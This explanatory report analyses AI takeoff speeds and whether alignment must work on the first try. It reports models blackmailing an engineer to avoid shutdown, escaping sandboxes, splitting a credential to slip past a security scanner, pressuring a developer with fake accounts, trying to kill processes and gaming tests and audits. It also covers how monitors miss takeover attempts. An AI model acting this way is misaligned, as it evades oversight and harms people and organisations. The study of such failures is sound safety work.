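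Over a thousandfold improvement, the length of a takeoff also depends much more on the starting pace than on which side of the threshold r is on. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take about seven and a half years. Swapping the two exponents gives an r of 0.83, the same as for chess, and the ten doublings take about fourteen years. But if the first doubling takes only a month, because a huge AI workforce has just started work, the totals are seven and a half months and fourteen months. An alignment team could therefore face a takeoff of about a year even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

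### What could hold it back?

The growth model leaves out experiments, which makes it overestimate speed. In the formula that Tadepalli uses, doubling research labour while experiment compute stays fixed makes progress only 46% faster. If r was estimated at 1.2 from a period when labour and compute grew together, r for labour alone would be about 0.66. But the model also assumes a fixed stock of computers, which makes it underestimate speed, because companies keep buying more. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against the objection about experiments, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is.

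Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that experiment time limits what intelligence can achieve. A more intelligent researcher chooses better experiments, but each one still takes just as long. Luuk compares a researcher who picks the best available idea 90% of the time with one who does so 10% of the time, where both otherwise choose at random. The first can be at most nine times as fast, however difficult the problem. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time in a physical field, where each test was slow, compared with 9.4 in a digital one.

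This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence could master new physical technologies within days, but a weaker reason to doubt a one-year takeoff in AI capabilities. Luuk accepts that purely digital fields allow much faster trial and error, and AI research is mostly digital. But a laboratory still has to wait for training runs to finish, and a two-month run cannot fit inside a five-week generation unless successive runs overlap.

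### Jumps are rare in history and on broad benchmarks

Whether progress looks like acceleration or a single jump can depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could support a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate of progress. Once unreleased models are included, a single jump no longer fits the data, and faster growth fits better.

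Large jumps have been rare in other technologies. DeepMind cites a search by Katja Grace and colleagues for sudden progress on measures that people were actively trying to improve. They found several jumps equivalent to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, but they had searched widely, and Grace concluded that the base rate for a discontinuity in AI was fairly low. One reason large jumps are rare is that a heavily researched problem splits into many smaller ones. A breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks if all of them need solving. If solving any one is enough, progress comes from many sources and none adds very much. DeepMind accepts that a completely new way of building AI might escape this pattern.

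Language models' performance on broad tests has also been fairly predictable. In one study that DeepMind cites, researchers predicted a large model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute. In another, predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were off by up to 20 points. Performance on individual tasks is more erratic, but DeepMind found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step. Its two examples both involved a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training compute, which is unusually large between models.

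Some apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model must get all twenty steps of a task right and has an 80% success rate at each step, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99% it does so 82% of the time. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump on the whole task. DeepMind warns against taking too much comfort from this, since completing the whole task is often what matters in practice.

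### A jump on a simulated network

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that looks like a jump from complete inability to reliable success, the kind DeepMind's plan cannot tolerate. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on AISI's hardest simulated company network, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in.

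OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed the test every time. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all eleven runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve. The samples are small, but eleven successes in eleven runs make a true success rate below 75% unlikely. The institute had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

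Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that the test had no security team watching, that OpenAI's safeguards were off, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Success in the test does not mean a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. The lack of safeguards doesn't explain the difference between the models, though, since the institute also disabled them for GPT-5.6 Sol.

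Partial scores would help to show whether the underlying improvement was smoother. If GPT-5.6 Sol usually got most of the way before failing, a modest gain at each stage could have turned consistent failure into consistent success, and a careful forecaster might have predicted it. If it usually got stuck near the beginning, the jump was much larger. The success counts fit both explanations. A large increase in the compute or research that went into GPT-6 Astra would also make the result less of a discontinuity.

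Even under the more reassuring explanation, anyone who judged the danger by completed attacks would have seen no warning from GPT-5.6 Sol before facing a model that almost always succeeded. Laboratories therefore need to track partial progress on dangerous tasks, which is becoming harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

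### Which scenarios does this favour?

The current acceleration falls between the slow and fast continuous scenarios. Suppose six months per generation was the pace before AI began to help much. At 1.9 times that pace, the ten steps of the slow takeoff would take about two years and eight months instead of five years. At 1.4 times, the estimate that includes all developers, they would take about three and a half years.

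A one-year takeoff needs an average of five times the old pace, so progress would have to keep accelerating. If the pace starts at 1.9 times the old one and doubles every year, roughly as it did at Anthropic over the past year, the ten steps take about eighteen months. If it doubles every six months, they take about thirteen. The evidence therefore favours a continuous takeoff of one to three years, and people writing alignment plans should expect something closer to the fast continuous scenario than the slow one. The slow scenario is still possible if the latest acceleration levels off, if experiments hold research back, or if developers choose to slow down.

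The discontinuous scenario has the least support. A jump on one hacking test is very different from a single model generation covering most of the distance to superintelligence, and broad measures of capability have not moved like that. But the historical base rates and the smooth benchmark trends come mostly from human research. Once AI does most of the research, it could find a new way of building AI much sooner than people would have, and the old trends would then be a poor guide to the size of the next step.

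## Must alignment work on the first try even if takeoff is slow?

Even in a slow takeoff, alignment must in one sense work on the first try, because once an AI exists that could take over the world, it must never attempt to. Practice on weaker models doesn't change that, but a slow takeoff can make the first try much more likely to succeed.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, makes the best-known case that a slow takeoff will not be enough. If they are right, whether takeoff lasts one year or five matters much less than it seems to.

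### The argument, premise by premise

1. Before the critical point, an AI that misbehaves cannot take control, so people survive the failure and can learn from it.
2. After the critical point, an AI that tried to take control would succeed, so nobody could correct the mistake.
3. Developers therefore have to choose and test their methods before the critical point, and the methods have to keep working after it.
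4. Conditions before and after differ in ways that affect whether the methods work.
5. At least one essential method will therefore probably fail when failure is final.

The world has not yet reached the critical point. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet that year and hacked other companies, and people were still around to investigate.

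None of the premises is about how long takeoff lasts. Yudkowsky compares the problem to raising a dragon in a city. What its keepers learn from the hatchling has to hold for an adult that could burn the city down, whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow up.

The most important difference between the two conditions is that a model past the critical point has a real opportunity to take over, and may know it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing whether a colleague would make a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. The townspeople could still throw him out, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, a model that would seize power only if it were sure of winning will pass every test it takes while it is weak. Developers can fake an opportunity, but a very capable model might recognise the fake.

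The need to succeed at the critical point is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that failure is likely. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because it almost certainly doesn't. People also landed on the moon at the first attempt, after practising in similar enough conditions. The argument therefore depends mostly on its fourth premise, that the conditions differ enough to break the methods.

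Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argues that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can already build small models of alignment failures, for example, and work toward standards for understanding an AI's internal workings that they can't yet meet.

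Christiano thinks the need to succeed on the first try makes alignment much harder for institutions but not so much harder scientifically. In most fields, a bad design fails and its makers have to fix it. But a company could sell useful AI for years without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to do the research that would prepare it for the critical point.

Another reason Yudkowsky doubts that early research will be enough is that later problems may stay hidden once models can deceive their developers about how aligned they are. He guesses that about half of superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after that point. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in weaker models first. He argues that if they fail to solve it, the other problems no longer matter, and if they succeed, they can see the other problems and work on them. This is a good answer as long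 as deception in weak models resembles deception in strong ones.

### Is there a single critical point?

People who argue that alignment must work on the first try usually picture one AI that could overpower everyone. Carlsmith thinks people might prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system. A gradual takeoff helps because defences can improve alongside the AIs they defend against.

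However, many of those defences would themselves be AIs. If the only protection against a superintelligent hacker is another superintelligence working in security, the two might be able to take over together. Developers could try to stop AIs from coordinating, but Carlsmith doubts this would work for highly superintelligent systems in settings that people don't understand.

A war or natural disaster could give many AIs a reason to seize power at the same time, even if they weren't coordinating, and people might be unable to deal with all the attempts. If the attempts were six months apart, people would have a better chance of containing one before the next began.

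The critical point therefore depends on how strong the defences are and how many AIs would act together, not just on how intelligent each AI is. Developers may not know when they have passed it. Even if the first model able to take over does not do so, the danger remains, because the next model could also take over.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares gives a more specific reason to expect alignment methods to fail. He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, but its alignment does not. The AI might master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, without specific training for its most impressive feats.

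Soares imagines a laboratory that trains a model in games and simulations to follow instructions, answer moral questions well and let certain characters switch it off. The training seems to work until the model becomes far more capable in general. Its habits of clear thinking still help in new situations, but it is no longer willing to be switched off, because staying on is useful for almost any goal.

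Capabilities may generalise further than alignment because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it does not correct a wrong goal that happens to produce the right behaviour throughout training. Soares cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured people's ancestors for passing on their genes, and it got them to do so by giving them hunger and a sex drive. Their descendants became clever enough to understand genetics and invent condoms, but they did not adopt the spread of their genes as a goal.

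The analogy between human evolution and AI training is weaker than it looks. Josh Clymer observes in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* that most people still want children, and many want their own genetic children. Christiano considers animal breeding a better comparison, because developers can shape a model deliberately. He thinks that if someone had bred humans for friendliness and obedience, they would probably be friendly and obedient across the whole present range of human behaviour, and the breeding might stop working only far outside that range.

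Christiano also thinks no single drastic transfer from low intelligence to high is needed, since developers can keep training a model as it becomes more capable. This argument depends most on the kind of takeoff. The sharp left turn is the claim that capabilities will suddenly become much more general and alignment will not keep up. In a continuous takeoff, that change would be spread over several generations of models, and each might reveal part of the problem while developers could still retrain the model. In a discontinuous takeoff, the whole change would come at once, and methods tested on the previous model would have to work despite it.

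A gradual turn could still be dangerous. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes compares advanced AI to a group of mathematicians who spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. They need no new data because they can produce ideas, judge which ones make sense, and build on those. An AI that could do this in every field would keep discovering options that nobody considered when training it, much as later humans gained the option of contraception, which early humans never had. Some researchers instead think alignment generalises further than capabilities. Byrnes attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, and is mostly pessimistic.

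The theory is also hard to test because Soares expects models to do better and better on alignment tests before the turn, so good results would not count against it. He says he might change his mind if models passed important capability thresholds without a turn. Models have become far more capable since 2022 with no obvious turn, which is some evidence against the theory, though Soares never said at what level of capability to expect one.

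### Does the case need a fast takeoff?

Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in *Asterisk* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that their case depends on a radical break between present AI and superintelligence, whether they admit it or not. Collier argues that if progress is continuous, even fairly fast, developers will have "more than one shot at the goal".

The alignment researcher Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title) that gradual progress gives developers more practice but still only one try. If astronomers discovered an asteroid heading for Earth so late that only one mission could reach it, engineers could use everything they already knew about spacecraft, but they would still have only one try, because a miss would kill everyone. Likewise, a weak AI that tries to take over and fails may teach developers something, but it doesn't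 give them experience with an AI that would succeed. Harms adds that the AI in the book's story can't improve itself much until after people have lost control.

In response, Collier withdrew the claim that the book relies on an intelligence explosion, but still held that only a radical break could make disaster certain. In the book's story, an AI named Sable thinks for one night and devises a workable escape plan. Collier asked why, if Sable is only a stronger version of models that people have contained before, nothing they learned from those models would help. She also denied that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. One might need biological manufacturing, for instance, which could require many slow experiments. Collier granted that the risk of catastrophe is unacceptably high, and Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove catastrophe certain.

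Harms is right about the number of tries, but Collier is also right that this number doesn't determine the odds of success. Someone can think a gradual takeoff has a 30% chance of ending in disaster and still accept that the disaster would be final.

A similar dispute arose over *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's statement of its position. It argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. Its main precedent is the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the strongest ones. Language models have improved more slowly. Collier notes that they have already spent plenty of time between the village idiot and Einstein in intelligence, a gap Yudkowsky once expected AI to cross almost instantly.

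Critics of *The Problem* objected that even three years of roughly human-level AI would change the situation greatly. They argued that everyone would be able to see that something enormous was happening, and that researchers could study misalignment in systems they could still contain. Researchers could also use those systems to do alignment research and to guard against stronger ones. One critic thought this window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A defender answered that people who plan to use the window are too sure of what it will look like, and that their various hopes could all fail for related reasons.

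The critics' best point is that the danger depends on whether AIs become willing to take over before, after, or at the same time as they become able to. If they become willing long before they are able, developers can catch them trying and test ways to stop them. If AIs become much better than people at everything long before any of them is willing, developers have very capable help that isn't working against them. The worst case is when both changes arrive in the same model, which is more likely if each model is a large step up from the last. Calendar time also matters, because a gap of two generations gives researchers a year in the slow takeoff but only ten weeks in the fast continuous one.

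Yudkowsky doubts that researchers would use even a long gap well enough. In his example, two dozen things change around the critical point. Researchers notice early signs of twelve and produce another six in the laboratory, but nobody foresees the remaining six. He concludes that everyone dies if those six make a third of the researchers' solutions fail. His critics reply that the changes need not come all at once in a gradual takeoff, and that only one of several overlapping safeguards might need to work. For example, if one reliable monitor is enough to expose a plot, people could survive losing a third of the monitors.

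### Aligning one successor at a time

Clymer hopes to avoid the leap to superintelligence by having each AI align a slightly stronger one. Suppose an AI can do research tasks that would take a human expert a year, and reliably follows instructions on them. Its developers ask it to build a successor they can trust with two-year tasks. That successor might then build one they can trust with work outside AI research, such as diplomacy or leadership.

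A weaker AI could train a stronger one in several ways. A team of one-year AIs might together grade a single two-year AI. They could also test it on questions whose answers they already have, such as forecasts of events that have since happened.

One objection is that splitting an enormous change into small steps only hides it. Clymer answers that the AI labour available for checking grows along with the work that needs checking, so the task need not get much harder from one step to the next. He also argues that an early AI in the chain might be able to seize power, but only by disobeying instructions on a research task much like those in its training. That situation departs far less from its training than being put in charge of an army and told to do what it thinks best.

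Critics of Clymer's essay replied that it assumes the hardest part, which is getting a trustworthy AI to start the chain. One pointed out that Anthropic's Claude was still cheating on one-hour programming tasks, where developers can at least check automatically whether it changed the tests. Nobody has an equivalent check for alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and so would already be too dangerous to trust. Clymer thinks an AI limited to year-long research projects would be enough. He accepts that it might be misaligned, but sees no reason to be confident that it would be.

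Even with the chain, the first try must succeed. The chain moves much of the difficulty to the start, since a first AI that only pretended to follow instructions could pass its own goals on to every successor. This still helps because the first AI is the weakest in the chain and the easiest for people to examine. (How well a supervisor can judge a slightly stronger system is a separate problem.) The chain depends more on small steps between AIs than on a long timeline, so it could still work in a fast continuous takeoff if the AIs did the checking quickly enough. A discontinuous takeoff would skip most of the AIs in the chain.

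### Ten small risks or one large one

Suppose that each of the ten steps in a continuous takeoff carries a risk q of a failure that nobody detects and nobody can undo. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through all ten is

(1 − q)^10

The table also shows two variations. In one, the critical point comes after the sixth step, so only four steps are dangerous. In the other, a single alignment method either works on all ten models or fails on all of them.

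| Risk per step | Success over ten independent steps | Success over four independent steps | Success if one shared flaw decides everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 92% | 98% |
| 5% | 60% | 81% | 95% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 10% | 35% | 66% | 90% |

Small risks add up quickly. A laboratory that was 90% sure of each new model would probably fail somewhere in ten independent steps.

The ten steps are safer than a single leap with a 50% risk of disaster only if q, the risk at each step, is below about 6.7%, because ten independent risks of that size compound to 50%. The gain from splitting the leap comes from what developers learn between steps and use to reduce the next risk. If the total risk stays the same, splitting gains nothing. If only four steps are dangerous, the risk at each can be as high as about 16% before the leap becomes safer.

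The 50% is an illustration, but informed people give estimates that high. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can.

For a given risk per step, correlation between steps improves the odds. With a 10% risk at each of ten steps, the chance of success is 90% if all the risk comes from one shared flaw, compared with 35% if the risks are independent. The phrase "first try" best fits the shared-flaw case, because all the danger falls on the first model past the critical point, and if that model is safe, the later ones are too. If the risks are independent, one safe model does not guarantee that the next will be safe.

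Correlation between safeguards is much more harmful, because it raises the risk at each step. Suppose that three monitors each miss 20% of takeover attempts. If their misses are independent, all three will miss an attempt 0.8% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three could miss an attempt 20% of the time. With one attempt at each of the ten steps, the chance of stopping every attempt would be 92% in the first case and 11% in the second.

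Hidden misalignment also limits how much we can learn from a record of good behaviour. Suppose a series of models is equally likely to be aligned or to be misaligned and waiting for a chance to win. If misaligned models never slip up, the probability of misalignment is still 50% after six generations of perfect behaviour. If they had a 30% chance of giving themselves away in each generation, the same record would reduce that probability to about 10%. Watching models for longer is therefore most useful while they are still bad at hiding misalignment.

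### What extra time can buy

Developers can use a slow takeoff to lower q. In six months they can look for causes that several failures share and build safeguards that don't all break in the same way. The fast continuous takeoff leaves much less time for this. If the rush raised the risk at each step from 3% to 8%, the chance of getting through all ten steps would fall from 74% to 43%.

Developers cannot run a harmless trial of an AI that could really take over, however much time they have. Having more time also doesn't mean companies will use it well, which is the institutional problem Christiano described. Even he does not think developers can safely rely on perfecting today's methods. According to Patel, Christiano expects better grading of models' work, and fixes for the ways models earn undeserved reward, to help for the next few generations. But he gives no single current approach more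 than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Developers would therefore need to spend much of the extra time looking for a better approach, as well as repairing each new model.

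## Do training, auditing and retraining still work in a faster takeoff?

In most of today's alignment work, developers train a model towards a written description of good conduct, audit it for signs that the training failed, and retrain it when they find a fault. This cycle can work when each model generation lasts six months. If a generation lasts five weeks, the cycle works only if AI does most of the labour. After a large jump in capability, nobody would know how far to trust the audits.

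### The bumpers scheme

The clearest description of this practice is *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by an Anthropic alignment researcher. The title refers to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. The essay argues that nobody is likely to understand alignment well enough soon to predict whether a particular training run will succeed, but that developers can still get a good result if they reliably notice failures and try again. Its seven-step scheme is for "early AGI", meaning systems about as good as human experts in at least some key fields.

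1. Start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but not how to behave.
2. Fine-tune it into a helpful, harmless and honest agent, using ratings from people and from other AIs as well as rewards for completing tasks.
3. Audit it at several points during this training, with many methods in parallel.
4. If an audit finds a warning sign, quickly work out the approximate cause.
5. Rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again, using what the fault revealed.
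6. Repeat until the model appears well aligned. If it keeps failing in the same way, change plans and try to explain why alignment looks so hard.
7. Release the model, keep monitoring it, and go back to step 4 if a serious warning sign appears.

Auditors can use interpretability, which means examining a model's internal workings rather than relying on its behaviour. They can also question the model outside its usual role as an assistant, or offer it fake opportunities to misbehave. The essay acknowledges that no single method is reliable enough, but predicts that half a dozen good ones will catch any dangerous model at this level of ability. To evade them all, a model would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its written reasoning or its internals, and tell real opportunities from many fake ones.

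The scheme works only if the cycle produces a model with no warning signs after a fairly small number of rounds, and if that model is actually aligned. The essay gives some early evidence for the methods. Audits of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found that they cheated on programming tasks, and changes to the training partially fixed this. In a separate trial, under favourable conditions, several audit methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioural tests would have missed.

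### How repeated audits can mislead

A developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes its audits may end up with one that passes them but is still misaligned. The essay acknowledges this danger and suggests that a developer with a full set of excellent audits might run the cycle thousands of times without much harm, while one with only two or three could get such a model by bad luck after a handful of rounds. It adds that the danger also depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with.

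A simple model shows why. Suppose that a share p of training attempts produce an aligned model, which always passes the audits, and that the audits also pass a share m of misaligned models. If the developer retrains until something passes, the chance that the result is misaligned is

(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m)

Suppose six audits each miss half of all misaligned models. If their misses are independent, m, the share of misaligned models that all six miss, is about 1.6%. But if four of the audits only observe behaviour, and the model can recognise a test, only two audits still work and m rises to 25%.

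| Training attempts that succeed | Chance of a misaligned result, all six audits working | Chance of a misaligned result, two audits working |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 10% | 12% | 69% |

The success rate of training also determines how long the cycle takes. With all six audits working, a developer needs about one correction round on average if training succeeds half the time, and about eight if it succeeds one time in ten. At eight weeks each, eight rounds would take 14 months, longer than two generations of the slow takeoff and longer than the entire fast continuous takeoff. A long series of failed rounds also suggests that training rarely works and that the model that finally passes deserves less trust.

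The real situation could be worse, because successive attempts aren't independent. A developer who fixes a fault that a test revealed may only be teaching the model to pass that test.

### When does alignment training carry over?

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude 4, when its testers found that models in fictional dilemmas would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mostly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, so it didn't prepare the model for situations where it could use software tools to act by itself.

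The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When they used responses that also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of these responses, it fell to about 1%.

A less direct method worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. It uses conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice that fits its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The AI itself is never tempted in these conversations, yet training on them also gave better results on a broader audit than training on conversations in which it is. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer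 to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks. Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, but the models adopted different values depending on which written description of good conduct they had first learned about.

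Anthropic's models show why a second attempt matters. The company trained Sonnet 4.5 directly on artificial temptations, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the broader training. A company with time for only one round would have stopped at Sonnet 4.5's fix, and the low blackmail rate would have made that fix look sufficient.

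These results come mainly from small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't know how well the methods will work on more capable ones. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was gloomier in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed only that carefully chosen training can generalize, not that it usually does.

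New faults have also kept appearing. After developers had made progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found AI agents altering records and hiding changes to code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a later, more serious failure outside the company. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of its task that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

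Newer models did better when testers tried them in the same kind of situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the training improved or the models realised they were being tested. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says that it is hard across the industry to tell whether a company's training has only taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks. Developers therefore don't know m in the model above.

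### Models that work for the grader

Reinforcement learning may teach models to seek high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Each version was taught that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

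A model that optimizes for the approval of whoever is scoring it will behave well whenever its inputs suggest it is being scored, so auditors will learn little about how it behaves otherwise. This problem can arise even if the model has no long-term plan and does not seek power.

More varied training might make the problem better or worse. Kutasov and colleagues found that safety training worked better with more varied practice environments. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical account of how traits spread during reinforcement learning, predicts that more variety for the same compute favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy. Variety therefore seems to strengthen whatever general habit earns reward, and that habit will be good only if cheating rarely earns reward.

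Companies can reduce cheating by models by checking training environments for loopholes, but this takes time. Kutasov and colleagues warn that laboratories are quickly adding new kinds of capabilities training, so standard safety data may not generalise as well as it used to. A fast takeoff would probably bring even more new environments and leave less time to check each one.

### METR's review of Anthropic's safety case

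*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines Anthropic's August 2026 rating of catastrophic misalignment risk as "low". The review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but did neither.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

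Anthropic's argument also depends on the models having limited capabilities. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, says the most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to undermine oversight without the company noticing. If that is true, the absence of any sign of serious plotting is good evidence that there is none. Otherwise, much of the rest of the case is weaker too. One of the report's limitations, according to Anthropic, is that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

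A good safety record so far is weak evidence that training, auditing and retraining will be enough later. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. In the slow takeoff, a company would have several reporting periods to notice its models getting better at evading oversight, but in the fast continuous takeoff, the claim about covert capabilities could become false between one report and the next.

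### How OpenAI repaired a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a round of correction that seems to have worked. The company had built a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods, and gave a limited number of staff access to it. The model had passed the existing tests, but its persistence led to failures that those tests didn't cover.

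One task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's staff told the model doing the task to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public website for code. To do this, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to prevent such posts, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the post but could not fully reverse even this mild failure, because other contestants had already seen the model's method and used it.

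In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential to look for other systems' private answers. The model split the credential into two pieces and reassembled it later, so the scanner never checked it whole. Each action looked acceptable by itself, and the existing controls examined one action at a time.

OpenAI paused access and turned these incidents into new tests. It found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained it to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the remaining cases minor, although in one of them the model tried to shut down every process it could on its machine, and failed only because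 the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

The repair succeeded under favorable conditions. Few people were using the model, the damage was small, and OpenAI could switch off access. The model also wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner. The problem would have been much harder to diagnose if the model had hidden this.

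The company also had time to pause, though the length of the pause is not stated. In the fast continuous takeoff, a newer model, perhaps with different faults, would replace the repaired one during a two-month pause.

A safeguard also works only if it is running. The OpenAI agents that escaped onto the internet in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning wasn't running at the time. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

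### Fitting a correction round into five weeks

In the earlier example, a correction round takes about eight weeks, so there is time for three rounds in a six-month generation but not for even one in a five-week generation.

A company could overlap the rounds by giving each new model its own repair team. The company would complete more repairs, but each would take just as long and still come too late for the faulty model. A repair would therefore be useful only if it also worked on the model's successor.

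Reusable training data is one of the parts of training, auditing and retraining best suited to a fast continuous takeoff, at least against known kinds of fault. Once a company has a good set of training conversations, like the ones in which Claude gives ethical advice, it can use them on each new model from the first day, so the time it took to write them no longer matters.

For new faults, the company has to shorten the round itself. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) shows how quickly AI can search for a fix. AIs had up to 48 hours to reduce each of ten well-known faults, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks, in a small model. They made progress on all ten, and the best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced human researchers had also proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and on those the AIs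 overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, however, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

The experiment covers only part of a correction round. Benchmarks for all ten faults already existed, so the AIs never had to discover that something was wrong. Each attempt needed only about 30 minutes of training on one chip, far less than it would take to retrain a frontier model. (Whether developers could trust AI with the harder parts of alignment research is a separate question.)

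The steps that stay slow limit how much AI can shorten a round. Suppose that skilled work takes five of the eight weeks, and that training runs and watching the repaired model in limited use take the other three. If AI does the skilled work ten times faster, the round takes three and a half weeks and fits once into a five-week generation. If AI does it instantly, the round still takes three weeks. To fit in three rounds, the company would also have to cut those three weeks by almost half.

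It could cut some of the waiting by buying more compute, rewinding less of the training, or running thousands of copies of the model in simulated workplaces. But a fault that appears only in week-long tasks takes about a week to observe, however many copies are running, unless the tasks get faster.

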